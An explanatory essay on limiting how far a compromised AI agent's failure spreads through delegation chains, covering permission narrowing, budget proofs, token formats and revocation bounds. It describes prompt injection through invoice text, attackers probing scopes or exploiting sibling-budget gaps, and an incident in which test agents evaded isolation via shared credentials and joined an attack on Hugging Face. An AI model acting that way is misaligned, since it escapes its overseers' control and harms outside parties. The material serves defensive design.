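# Limiting how far one compromised AI agent's failure can spread through a delegation chain

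## What is a delegation chain, and what does it mean to bound a failure in it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, together with some of its permissions, and the second agent can do the same. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from the person who started the work to the last tool. If one agent in the chain makes a mistake or falls under an attacker's control, other agents may act on the result, and the harm can spread far from where it began. Containment researchers try to prove an upper limit on that harm before anything goes wrong.

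The phrase "bounded cascade containment" comes from *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), where it means a limit on the unauthorized actions that can follow once the system detects a violation. The underlying ideas are much older. By the 1970s, computer scientists had described one of them, least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs.

### How agents work and why they delegate

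A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Each action is a tool call, which names an operation, such as reading a file or transferring funds, and supplies its parameters (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*). Ordinary software then sends the call to a local function or an outside service and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from.

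This design does not fix the sequence of tool calls in advance, so nobody can review it beforehand. It also puts the user's instructions in the same context as retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents, any of which an attacker may have written. Prompt injection means planting text in that material so that the model follows it as an instruction.

Like people, agents delegate when a task is too large or too varied for one worker, or when parts of it can be done in parallel. An agent can do a subtask itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, use another agent with an established record, or try a new one. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that these options differ in cost and in how much confidence they deserve. They also stress that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work, which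 makes it more than dividing up a task.

Reid and colleagues concluded from talks with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel. But agents that nobody meant to connect can still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

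### An example with four agents

Suppose a finance manager asks a coordinating agent, A, to process a batch of invoices. A asks agent B to read them and agent C to pay them. Some of the invoices are in a foreign language, so B asks agent D to translate those. Their permissions are as follows.

| Agent | Receives its task from | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| A, coordinator | the finance manager | read 400 invoices, write to the ledger, send email, pay up to $50,000 |
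| B, reader | A | read 40 invoices |
| C, payer | A | pay up to $5,000, on the strength of B's summary |
| D, translator | B | read 4 invoices |

Two delegation chains start at the manager here, one running through A and B to D and the other through A to C. Together they form a delegation tree with the manager at the root. No chain connects D with C. D cannot instruct C, and C has never received anything directly from D.

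Now suppose an attacker gains control of D, perhaps through text hidden in an invoice. D can open four invoices and cannot pay anyone, but it can return a translation with a false amount or bank account. B copies the false detail into its summary, C relies on the summary, and up to $5,000 goes to the wrong place.

### Tokens, scopes and enforcement points

Software needs a record that the agents cannot alter to check any of these permissions. In many designs this record is a delegation token, a small signed data file that goes with each hand-off. Patil's version names the delegating agent (the issuer) and the receiving agent (the recipient). It also contains the permitted actions, an expiry time, a statement of the user's intent, a set of policy rules, and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the parent token from which it gets its authority. A central service signs the token so agents cannot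 write their own.

D's token would therefore name B as issuer and D as recipient, list four invoices, expire in perhaps an hour, and contain the fingerprint of the token that B received from A. An auditor can trace any action by D back to the finance manager by following the fingerprints from token to token. Altering a token breaks the link because its fingerprint no longer matches.

The *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a delegation chain as the sequence of actors through which authorization has passed from the original user to the current actor. An earlier standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020), specified a way to request and issue tokens that express delegation on the web. Muruaga objects that the earlier standard records a chain without narrowing it. The token can show that authority passed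 from A to B to D, but the standard does not compute a smaller set of permissions at each step.

That set of permissions is the agent's scope. In SentinelAgent it is a set of permitted actions. Muruaga's definition is richer and covers resources, types of action, classes of data and forbidden combinations of actions. The rule that a delegated scope may be narrower than the delegator's but never wider is called attenuation. Written with σ for scope and *i* for the position in the chain, it is

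σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ

so B may pass on any of its 40 invoices and cannot pass on a 41st. Attenuation is one form of limit among several. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets it beside delegation that may continue only to a fixed depth, delegation that holds only under stated conditions (a region, for instance), and delegation that several people must approve. The same work notes that access to resources is easier to constrain than everything an agent might do, which helps explain why most of the formal results are about resources.

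A scope does little unless something enforces it. An enforcement point is software outside the model that permits or blocks each action. When D requests a fifth invoice, the enforcement point compares the request with D's token and blocks it. Writing "never open other invoices" into D's instructions is a weaker safeguard, because an attacker who controls the model's output can make it ignore that sentence. Muruaga therefore does not treat an approval rule in a prompt as equivalent to one in an enforcement point.

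### Compromised agents and faulty agents

A compromised agent is one whose outputs or actions serve an attacker. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) considers the severe case, in which the attacker decides everything the model outputs, and requires the system to keep the agent within its delegated authority even then. A faulty agent makes mistakes without an attacker's involvement. For example, D might misread a comma as a decimal point and turn a bill of 1,250 into one of 1.25.

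Reid and colleagues distinguish cascading reliability failures from cascading infections. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent accepts another's mistaken output as valid and builds on it. In a cascading infection, malicious instructions inside messages copy themselves from agent to agent, sometimes changing form on the way.

The difference affects what a proof has to cover. Muruaga's attacker can learn the limits of a scope by watching which actions succeed and which fail, and can keep probing for a whole session. A faulty agent doesn't probe. A limit that holds for every action D could take therefore also covers D's honest mistakes. But an error rate measured on honest mistakes gives no assurance about an attacker who picks the most damaging action.

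Infection also increases how much the attacker can reach. If D's translation contains only a false number, B has bad data but isn't compromised. If it contains an instruction that B obeys, B is compromised too, and the attacker can reach 40 invoices instead of the four reachable through D alone.

### Three routes by which a failure travels

Permissions are the most obvious route by which a failure spreads. A compromised agent can misuse any permission delegated to it, and so can any agent to which it passes that permission. In the example, a failure in D can reach four invoices by this route but goes no further, because D has delegated to nobody.

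A failure also grows with time, because an agent that goes wrong keeps acting at machine speed until someone stops it. Suppose the attacker had taken over C instead of D, and that C could make one $500 payment a minute. Stopping C after four payments would limit the loss to $2,000, but after ten payments the whole $5,000 would be gone.

A failure can also spread through outputs that other agents read. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) separates this route from the delegation tree. Authority runs down the tree from parent to child, while the influence of data runs across it, wherever one agent reads what another has written. Here the influence runs up from D to B and then sideways to C. Every check passes, because D had permission to read the invoice and return a translation, B to summarise it, and C to pay on the summary. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related weakness in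 the models themselves, which tend to comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass unquestioned from agent to agent in a long chain.

Failure could spread by all three routes in a July 2026 incident recounted by Zhan and colleagues. OpenAI was running agents in internal cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents legitimately held shared credentials for a software repository, and they used it to leave one another messages. A monitoring system raised a flag, but nobody recognized its importance at the time, and the tests continued. Staff later halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had set up a new message board, where some 1,200 of them traded more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that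 hosts AI models. These agents were more like peers than a delegation tree, so the invoice example is an imperfect match, but the incident shows that rightful permissions, slow recognition and shared outputs can add to one another.

### Three kinds of bound

The blast radius of an agent is the most harm its failure can cause, measured in a stated unit. A containment bound is an upper limit on the blast radius, proven under stated assumptions. Each route by which a failure can spread needs a different kind of containment bound.

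A **reach bound** limits what a compromised agent can touch with its own permissions. If the enforcement point works, D can open only invoices within its scope, so at most four. Muruaga proves more generally that the set of resources within reach never grows from one hand-off to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi measured the effect in 2,000 randomly generated delegation scenarios, in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. When every agent carried the same broad credential, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100. When a broker issued a narrowed token at each hand-off, it could reach 1.5 on average. That average mostly reflects how small the simulated subtasks were. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells such controls, emphasize instead that with narrowed tokens the reach depends on the task and does not change as the environment grows.

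An **action bound** limits how much an agent does before it is stopped. Let *r* be the highest rate at which the agent can act and *T* the longest delay between a chosen starting moment and the moment when the enforcement point begins to refuse its calls. The number of actions *N* then satisfies

*N* ≤ *r* × *T*

If C makes one payment a minute and the delay is four minutes, C makes at most four payments. SentinelAgent's containment property is a bound of this type. The bound depends on revocation, the withdrawal of a permission already granted. Revocation must also cover any permissions the agent has passed on.

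A **taint bound** limits the effects a failure can have through outputs. Taint is the mark given to any output that depends on a faulty or compromised one. D's false translation is tainted, and so is B's summary once B reads and uses the translation. To follow taint, a system needs a provenance graph, which records which agent or task read which output, and when. It also needs a list of protected effects, the actions on the outside world that tainted work must never cause. C's payments belong on that list, but a draft that nobody acts on might not.

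The taint bound depends on C's spending limit, which caps the loss at $5,000, and not on anything in D's token. If B had given D one invoice instead of four, the reach bound would have fallen by three quarters, but the possible loss would have stayed the same, as long as one false translation can justify a payment of that size. If A also paid based on B's summary, the possible loss would rise to A's $50,000, even though D's permissions stayed the same.

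### Units, starting moments and assumptions

To check a claim that "the blast radius is small," we need to know what is being counted. D's blast radius is four if we count invoices, zero if we count dollars that D can itself spend, and 5,000 if we count dollars that D can cause someone else to misspend. All three figures are correct, and none of them can be computed from the others.

When the count starts matters as much. Suppose the attacker takes over D at 9:00, C makes the bad payment at 9:05, a monitor raises an alarm at 9:20, and from 9:21 the enforcement point refuses everything D tries. A bound measured from the compromise has to include the $5,000, but one measured from detection can correctly be zero because the money had already left. The published bounds differ on both points.

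| Work | What the bound counts | When the count starts |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga | resources within reach, each weighted by its potential for harm | at the compromise |
| Dantuluri and Sundi | combinations of tool and resource within reach | at the compromise |
| Patil | unauthorized actions | when the system detects a violation |
| Zhan and colleagues | tainted protected effects | after an alert, once every site has confirmed that its blocks are in place |

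A bound counted from the compromise is a stronger guarantee because it holds even if nobody notices it. Reach can be bounded this way because a scope is in place before the attack. For actions and taint, someone or something must first raise an alarm, so the last two bounds in the table don't include the time before the alarm.

Each of these results also depends on a different set of assumptions, though all four works assume that the enforcement software can be trusted. Muruaga's baseline assumption is that the attacker controls a single party in the chain, and Patil assumes that at least one agent in any chain is honest. Zhan and colleagues assume that every registered message and action passes through their software, that the alert correctly identifies where the fault began, and that the misbehaving agent does not adapt to evade the controls. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that the system can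 tell which program is presenting a token. When they tested a case that broke this assumption, by letting the attacker present the victim's identity together with a stolen token, the broker accepted the token.

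## How does narrowing permissions at each hand-off limit what a compromised agent can reach?

Attenuation, the rule that permissions never widen at a hand-off, limits what a compromised agent can reach. For a plain set of permissions, a short proof shows that if the rule holds at each hand-off, no agent in the chain can hold a permission that an earlier one lacked. Quantities such as money or accumulated risk are harder to limit, because two agents can each stay within a limit and still exceed it together.

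### The subset rule and its proof

Number the members of a chain from 0 to *n*, starting with the person who set the task, and write σᵢ for the scope of member *i*. Attenuation requires σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ at each hand-off. The rule compares only neighbours, but it implies

σₙ ⊆ σ₀

for a chain of any length. The proof is by induction. For a chain of length 0, the claim is that σ₀ contains itself, which is true. Now suppose that σₖ ⊆ σ₀ for some *k*. The next hand-off gives σₖ₊₁ ⊆ σₖ, and a subset of a subset is a subset, so σₖ₊₁ ⊆ σ₀. The claim therefore holds for every member of the chain.

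The argument works from any starting point, which is why it matters for containment. Suppose an attacker takes over agent B in the invoice example. Every agent that B creates, and every agent that those agents create, has a scope inside B's 40 invoices, so the attacker cannot reach any other invoice by having B delegate, no matter how many agents it creates.

Capturing agents in different branches does extend the attacker's reach. An attacker who controls both C and D has the union of their scopes, which is four invoices plus payments of up to $5,000. That union is still within A's scope because both agents got their permissions from A.

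Software can enforce the rule by rejecting any proposed scope that is too wide, or by computing the scope itself. If B asks for D to receive a set *Q*, the software issues σ_B ∩ *Q*, the part of *Q* that B holds. This is always a subset of σ_B, so no request from B can break the rule.

This assumes that an agent can gain permissions only through a hand-off. If D were allowed to edit the access policy, it could give itself access to the remaining 396 invoices even though every hand-off had obeyed the subset rule. Delegated scopes must therefore exclude permission to change permissions, or that permission must be counted as including every permission it could be used to obtain.

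### Capabilities and the spread of rights

Computer scientists faced this problem long before there were AI agents. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) defined operations for protecting separate computations and for sharing objects between users on a machine that ran several programs at once. Their work introduced the word "capability" to the field in 1966, according to the historical chapter *Early Capability Architectures*. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A program that holds one can pass on a copy with fewer rights, and delegation tokens follow the same idea.

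Modern work on agents still draws on it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, states a theorem about skills, which are third-party add-ons that give an agent new abilities. If capabilities are the only source of authority in an environment, no skill can gain more than the transitive closure of the capabilities it declares, meaning everything it can reach by following them through any number of steps. This limit is looser than the subset rule because it also includes any further capabilities held by components that a declared capability leads to.

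Without a rule of this kind, it can be impossible to predict who will end up with which rights. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), asked whether a given subject, such as a user or program, could ever acquire a particular right to a given object, which they called the safety problem. In their model, a table called the access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Langweg, in *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model*, lists the six basic operations that can change the table: entering or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object.

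Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system built from these operations. Rothstein (2005) outlines the proof in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*. It makes the table imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. New subjects extend the tape, and the rights in the cells stand for the symbols written on it. The designer can arrange for one special right to appear only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether that right appears could also predict whether any program halts, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

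*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later identified two errors in the 1976 paper, but the general result still holds. One error was in a proof about how hard the question is for systems where each command performs a single operation.

A more restrictive set of rules can make the question easy to answer. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts that in the same year, 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which an algorithm can answer it in time proportional to the system's size. This system, the take-grant model, represents subjects and objects as points in a graph. A subject with a "take" right over another point may copy that point's rights, and a subject with a "grant" right over another point may give that point rights it holds. Whether a right can spread from one point to another depends on whether the graph contains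 suitable paths between them.

A narrowing-only rule is stricter still. Agents may create any number of new agents, so the access matrix can grow without limit, but each new row copies part of an existing row. A permission that is missing from every row at the start can therefore never appear. We can tell whether any descendant of A could open an invoice outside A's 400 by checking only A's scope. We cannot use that scope to predict exactly which agents will receive which permissions, since that depends on how the models behave, but containment requires only an upper limit on those permissions.

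### Scopes and budgets in the Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga applies the subset rule to a richer kind of permission in a model called the Agentic Principal Chain. A principal is any party that can hold authority, whether a person, an agent or a piece of infrastructure. Software outside the language model keeps a signed record of each principal's authority during a working session, and every scope in the record has four components:

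S = (resources, actions, data classes, prohibited combinations)

The last component lists actions that are each permitted alone but must not occur together in one session, such as reading a confidential document and sending an external email.

When one principal delegates to another, the software takes the "meet" of two scopes, written ⊓. It intersects the first three components and combines the prohibitions:

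S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (resources₁ ∩ resources₂, actions₁ ∩ actions₂, classes₁ ∩ classes₂, prohibitions₁ ∪ prohibitions₂)

Permissions can only disappear under this operation, and prohibitions can only accumulate. The order of the scopes does not matter, and applying the same scope twice changes nothing. For a principal *pᵢ* who receives authority from *pᵢ₋₁*, the scope is

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

where S_role is the scope attached to the recipient's role. This second scope matters when the delegator is careless or compromised. If B tried to pass all 40 invoices to D, but the translator role covered only the four in a foreign language, D would still receive four.

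A scope limits what a principal may access, but not how much total harm it may do. Muruaga adds a delegation budget with six ceilings, on delegation depth, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, cross-domain actions, and computing cost. Agents cannot negotiate these ceilings, which can only decrease along the chain.

To measure cumulative blast radius, the organisation gives every resource a score between 0 and 1. With Muruaga's default weights, the score is

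blast(r) = 0.4 × breadth + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Breadth reflects how many people or systems are affected, and irreversibility reflects how hard the damage would be to undo in time. In Muruaga's illustrations, an entry in one person's calendar scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88. Sending external email scores 0.78, largely because nobody can take the email back.

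### The proof of Blast Radius Monotonicity

Let βᵢ be the ceiling on cumulative blast radius for principal *pᵢ*, and let *uᵢ* be the amount already used. Muruaga defines the principal's maximal blast radius as the set of resources that are in scope and that the remaining budget can cover:

BR(pᵢ) = { r in the resources of S(pᵢ) : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − uᵢ }

The theorem, which Muruaga calls Blast Radius Monotonicity, is that this set never grows from one hand-off to the next:

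BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

To prove it, take any resource *r* in BR(pᵢ). It lies in the scope of *pᵢ*, and the meet guarantees that it also lies in the scope of *pᵢ₋₁*. Next compare the budgets. The ceiling cannot rise, so βᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁. The recipient also starts with everything its delegator has used already on its account, so *uᵢ* ≥ *uᵢ₋₁*. Together these give

βᵢ − uᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₋₁

Since *r* fits within the smaller remaining budget, it fits within the larger one, so it also belongs to BR(pᵢ₋₁). The same step applies at every later hand-off, so by induction the set never grows along the chain. The proof requires each resource to have the same score for every agent. If an invoice scored 0.01 for D and 0.90 for B, it could fall within D's budget but outside B's.

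In the invoice example, suppose A has a ceiling of 1.00. Muruaga's default is to multiply the ceiling by 0.7 at each hand-off, so B and C get 0.70 and D gets 0.49. Suppose an invoice scores 0.01, the accounting ledger 0.50 and the payment account 0.60, and external email has Muruaga's score of 0.78. Before anyone has used any budget, the sets are as follows.

| Agent | Ceiling | Maximal blast radius at the start |
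|---|---|---|
| A, coordinator | 1.00 | 400 invoices, accounting ledger, external email, payment account |
| B, reader | 0.70 | 40 invoices |
| C, payer | 0.70 | payment account |
| D, translator | 0.49 | 4 invoices |

D's set lies inside B's, which lies inside A's. The theorem does not cover how D's set relates to C's, because D and C are on different chains. It also does not limit dollar amounts. C's $5,000 limit depends on the amount in each payment request, and Muruaga leaves checking such parameters to other software.

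The definition tests each resource separately, so a maximal blast radius lists the resources a principal could touch next. If each access deducts the resource's score from a cumulative budget, A cannot touch everything on its list. Opening all 400 invoices would use 4.00, but A's budget would run out after 100 invoices. The theorem is about the list, and the cumulative budget can limit access much more tightly.

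The budget can also block legitimate work. Suppose A uses 0.30 before it delegates to C. C's ceiling is 0.70, and C inherits the 0.30 as already used, which leaves 0.40. The payment account scores 0.60, so C cannot do its job of making the payment, even though nothing has gone wrong. Whoever sets the scores and ceilings has to leave room for inherited use, but leaving more room also lets an attacker do more.

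### The tests on 99 chains

Muruaga wrote a reference implementation in Python and ran it on 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight hops and 20 categories of attack. The software correctly allowed the action in 23 scenarios and refused it in the other 76. The scenarios included attempts to widen a scope, exhaust a budget, act under the wrong identity and use an expired authorization. In a separate set of attacks, where the attacker knew the design, the software blocked an attempt to make three transfers when the limit was two and an attempt to act beyond the permitted depth of delegation.

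A correct proof covers every chain, so it does not depend on these tests. The tests are evidence that the code followed the model's rules in 99 cases where Muruaga had defined the right answer. They can't give a failure rate for deployed systems, because the cases are not a random sample of real use. Muruaga acknowledges that the proofs are not machine-checked and that the adaptive attacks came from the author rather than an outside team. The published description of the 99 scenarios does not mention several children drawing on one parent's budget, the case where the theorem most needs scrutiny.

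### A bound that never grows can still be large

The theorem allows a child's blast radius to equal its parent's. If every role in a chain had the same broad scope and every ceiling stayed at 1.00, all the agents could reach the same resources and the theorem would still hold. Muruaga acknowledges this and replies that the default factor of 0.7 makes the bound strictly decreasing. That is true of the ceiling, which falls to about 0.06 of its original value after eight hand-offs, but the set of reachable resources may not shrink. D could pass its four invoices to another translator with a ceiling of 0.34, and all four would remain within reach because each scores only 0.01. The reduction comes mainly from giving each agent a small scope, which the theorem does not require.

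Narrowing permissions further down the chain also doesn't contain a failure near the top. A compromised coordinator can still reach all 400 invoices, the accounting ledger, email and up to $50,000, however narrow the scopes below it are. Coordinators are exposed to attack because they read results from every branch, and any result may contain injected instructions.

The subset rule contributes to the problem because A must hold the authority to make payments before it can delegate that authority to C, even if A never makes a payment itself. The finance manager could instead give the payment permission directly to C. If A were then compromised, it could not pay anyone with its own permissions, although it could still mislead C about what to pay. But the manager would have to know in advance which agents will need which permissions, and a coordinator is used partly to avoid that.

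### Do siblings share a budget?

The theorem compares one child with one parent. A coordinator usually has several children, and the theorem does not limit their combined spending. Suppose A has a ceiling of 1.00 and has used 0.30, leaving 0.70. Under the theorem, each child can also have up to 0.70 left. If three children track their spending separately, they can spend 2.10 in total, three times what A had left, while every parent-child pair still satisfies the inequality in the proof.

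The default factor reduces the excess without removing it. Each child then has a ceiling of 0.70, less the 0.30 already used, which leaves 0.40. Three children could together use 1.20, still well above 0.70. A compromised coordinator could exploit this by creating ten children, which could use 4.00 between them. None of the six ceilings would stop it, because they include one on the depth of delegation but none on the number of children.

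Muruaga does not settle whether sibling agents share one tally of the delegation budget or each have their own. The paper defines a chain as an ordered sequence of principals, so siblings never appear in the definition or the proof. It describes the budget as part of a session-wide state that the infrastructure maintains, which would fit a single tally for everyone, but it also gives each principal its own figure for the budget used. For agents that work at the same time, Muruaga requires the enforcement point to check prohibited combinations one request after another and to update the budget used atomically, in one indivisible step, before each action. The second rule keeps simultaneous requests from corrupting a tally, but it does not specify whether siblings share one. Muruaga also argues that the theorem survives when an attacker controls several principals. The theorem does hold for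 each principal taken alone, but it does not limit their combined total.

Another problem arises if the parent uses more of its budget after a hand-off. Suppose A delegates to B with 0.30 used, leaving B with 0.40. A then uses another 0.50, which leaves A with 0.20. If B's tally stays at 0.30, B can reach any resource in both scopes that scores between 0.20 and 0.40, but A cannot. The child's blast radius is then no longer inside the parent's, so the theorem does not hold at that point.

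Muruaga writes that a child "must inherit the consumed budget of its parent as a floor", and calls cumulative tracking an invariant, a condition that must always hold. So for the theorem to be true throughout a session, B's tally must be updated whenever A spends more. A programmer could easily read "inherit" as an instruction to copy the figure once, at the hand-off, but that software would satisfy the theorem only until A's next action. Muruaga does not describe how B should receive the updates.

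The proof does not require B's spending to be added to A's tally. If B spends its 0.40 and A's tally does not change, A can still spend its own 0.70, for a total of 1.10. So even a chain without siblings can exceed the amount that remained at the top. A single tally shared by every principal would solve all of these cases. With Muruaga's atomic updates, simultaneous requests could not spend the same remainder twice, as long as the software checked the balance in the same step as the update.

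Another solution is to divide the budget in advance. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires that the children's combined budgets never exceed the parent's for any kind of resource, a rule it calls a conservation law. The coordinator first holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent. It can then divide the rest equally, in proportion to each task's expected difficulty, or by negotiation. If A has 0.70 left and reserves 10 percent, an equal split gives three children 0.21 each. When a child finishes, its unused share returns to a common pool.

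Both remedies have drawbacks. With a shared tally, one compromised child can use up everything and leave its siblings unable to work. With a fixed split, a compromised child can waste only its own share, but a child with 0.21 cannot use a shared document that scores 0.40, even though the document was within the parent's limit. An organisation that values containment over convenience will usually prefer the split.

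Ye and Tan tested their law on the computing budgets of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. Across 50 topics, the allocations never broke the law. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The number of tokens a model call uses is known only once the call has finished, so an agent can exceed its budget by as much as its last call uses. Blast scores avoid this problem because the organisation assigns them beforehand, so the enforcement point can refuse an action before it happens.

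### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Muruaga has central infrastructure compute each new scope. Some tokens let the agent holding them narrow the scope without contacting the issuer, and use cryptography to prevent anyone from widening it.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are the best-known early version. The issuer attaches to the token a code computed with a secret key. To narrow the token, the holder adds a condition, such as "only these four invoices", and computes a new code from it, using the old code as the key. The holder then passes on the token with the new code and keeps the old code. The recipient can add more conditions in the same way, but can't remove the holder's condition without the old code, which can't be worked out from the new one. The service that receives the token knows the secret key, so it can recompute the sequence of codes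 and check whether the final one matches.

Tomašev and colleagues proposed delegation tokens for AI agents based on this design. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that every service that checks a macaroon needs the issuer's secret, and could therefore forge one. Biscuit, a later token format, avoids this by using public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can make. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. Its holder can add blocks but not remove them, and the blocks can contain rules written in Datalog, a logic language.

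Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol adds identities for agents and defines how the tokens travel with requests to tools and other agents. In one worked example, a person's system signs a first block that permits searching and email, with a budget of 500 cents, at most three delegations and a 30-minute time limit. A coordinating agent adds a block for a specialist that permits only searching, with a budget of 100 cents. When the specialist calls a search service, the service checks the signatures and rules of both blocks. A request to send email would fail because the second block doesn't permit it, even though the first does. Since a request has to satisfy every block, the specialist's permissions are the intersection of those in the blocks, as in Muruaga's meet.

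In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which were six attacks repeated 100 times each. A program that checks fixed rules should give the same answer every time, so this is closer to six successful tests than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens without the delegation rules stopped four of the six attacks but missed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation without a stated purpose. In a further 100 tests, attempts to add tools, raise a budget or extend an expiry time also failed. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and verification took less than a millisecond after five delegations.

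These tokens guarantee that a recipient gets no more access than its delegator had, but the delegator decides how much to narrow it. A compromised B could add a block that passes D access to all 40 invoices, and the token would still be valid, whereas a role scope set by the infrastructure would limit D to four. Cryptography also cannot stop a service from skipping the checks, so the enforcement point must still be trustworthy.

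A more basic limitation is that narrowing each token's budget does not cap total spending. Prakash specifies that a budget in a token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. The service checks that the declared figure is acceptable but does not add up what the agent has spent, and Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents. A coordinator with 100 cents could therefore issue three valid tokens for 100 cents each. A service that checks a token on its own can see that the token forbids email, but it cannot see what two sibling agents have just spent elsewhere. Enforcing a shared budget therefore requires a shared record, even though scopes can be narrowed offline.

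### Agents with more than one delegator

So far each agent has received its authority from a single source, but in practice two coordinators may use the same translator. Suppose D also works for an agent in the sales department, which lets it email customers. If the enforcement point combined D's permissions from both jobs, D could read invoices and send email while doing either job, although neither delegator had granted both permissions.

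Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, tie each request to the specific path of delegations that supports it. Let *π* be a path from the original user to agent *i*, and let each hand-off along it carry a scope. The most that agent *i* may ever do through that path lies within the intersection of those scopes:

Dᵢ^π ⊆ scope₁ ∩ scope₂ ∩ … ∩ scopeₖ

What the agent may do at time *t* in context *c*, written Eᵢ^π(t, c), must stay within that limit:

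Eᵢ^π(t, c) ⊆ Dᵢ^π

This property is called non-escalation within a path. It holds because the software builds the second set of permissions by removing operations from the first. The enforcement software takes the path from authenticated records, so an agent cannot choose one with more permissions, and it does not combine permissions from separate paths. In the example, D can email a customer under the path from sales, but cannot email anyone as part of the invoice work.

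Muruaga compares a child with its parent, and scopes cannot widen again within a session. Khan and Syed instead compare what an agent may do now with what the path originally allowed. Current authority can therefore fall when a monitor reports a problem with another agent on the path, and rise again after a recovery, but never above the original limit. In one of their worked cases, an agent may both read and write until an agent above it becomes "degraded", after which it may only read, even though its token has not changed. The software also refuses to let the agent write if the required report on the agent above it is missing or out of date.

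*Agent-ZTA* has no cumulative budget, so it avoids the sibling problem but does not limit total harm. Khan and Syed also report no experiments. Their results follow from the definitions, provided the delegation records are authentic and every request passes through the enforcement point.

Keeping the paths separate controls which permissions D can use for each request, but D can still carry information from one request to another. For example, D can read an invoice under the path from B and then include its contents in an email to a customer under the path from sales, with both requests staying within their limits.

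## How much can a compromised agent do before its permissions are withdrawn?

Narrow permissions limit what a compromised agent can reach, but not how often it can use that access. An agent with access to customer records can keep reading them until something stops it. How much it does before then depends on how fast it acts, how long the compromise goes unnoticed, and how long the withdrawal takes to take effect at every enforcement point.

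### SentinelAgent's risk tiers

Patil's SentinelAgent enforces seven properties, the fifth of which limits how much a compromised agent can do before its permissions are withdrawn. When the central service detects a violation, it marks the offending token and all its descendants as revoked and sends out revocation signals. What the agent can still do depends on the risk tier of the tool it is using.

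| Tier | Examples | When the system checks for revocation | Actions possible after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | writing personal data, deleting records, payments | before every call | none |
| Medium | reading personal data | once per heartbeat interval | those that fit into one interval |
| Low | reading public data | in a later audit | no limit |

The heartbeat interval, *h*, is the longest time an agent may act before the system checks again that its permission still stands. Patil prints the bound as

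B(i) ≤ R_level × h, where R_level is 0, h or ∞

Here *i* is the step at which the system detects the violation, and the three values of R_level are for the high, medium and low tiers. For the medium tier, the formula multiplies a time by itself, so a 30-second heartbeat gives 900 square seconds instead of a number of actions. Patil's argument below the formula is sound, however. An agent can perform at most *h* × throughput actions in one interval, so an agent that makes two calls a second can make at most 60. The formula would be correct if the middle value of R_level were the agent's rate of action instead of *h*. A model checker found no violations of the property in a simplified version of the design, but that kind of search does not catch a wrong unit in a printed formula.

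Patil also writes that the agents themselves check for revocation at each heartbeat, but a compromised agent could skip the check. For the bound to hold, the enforcement point has to record the time of the last successful check and refuse calls once that is more than *h* ago. SentinelAgent's proxy, which already intercepts every tool call, would be a natural place to do this.

Because the count starts at detection, even the high tier's bound of zero leaves out whatever the agent did before the alarm.

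### Counting from the compromise

To count from the compromise instead, we have to add up every period in which the agent can still act. The detection delay, t_detect, runs from the compromise to the alarm. The revocation delay, t_revoke, runs from the alarm until the service that answers heartbeat checks has the new information. An enforcement point that made its last check just before that moment can go on accepting calls for another *h*. Finally, some actions may have passed their last check without having taken effect yet. If there are at most *m* of these, and *r* is the highest rate at which the agent can act, the total is

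N ≤ r × (t_detect + t_revoke + h) + m

Here is the calculation for an agent that makes two calls a second.

| Source | Size | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| Revocation delay | 5 seconds | 10 |
| Heartbeat interval | 30 seconds | 60 |
| In flight | 4 calls | 4 |
| Total | | 1,274 |

The detection delay accounts for 94% of the total, and it is the part that SentinelAgent's bound leaves out.

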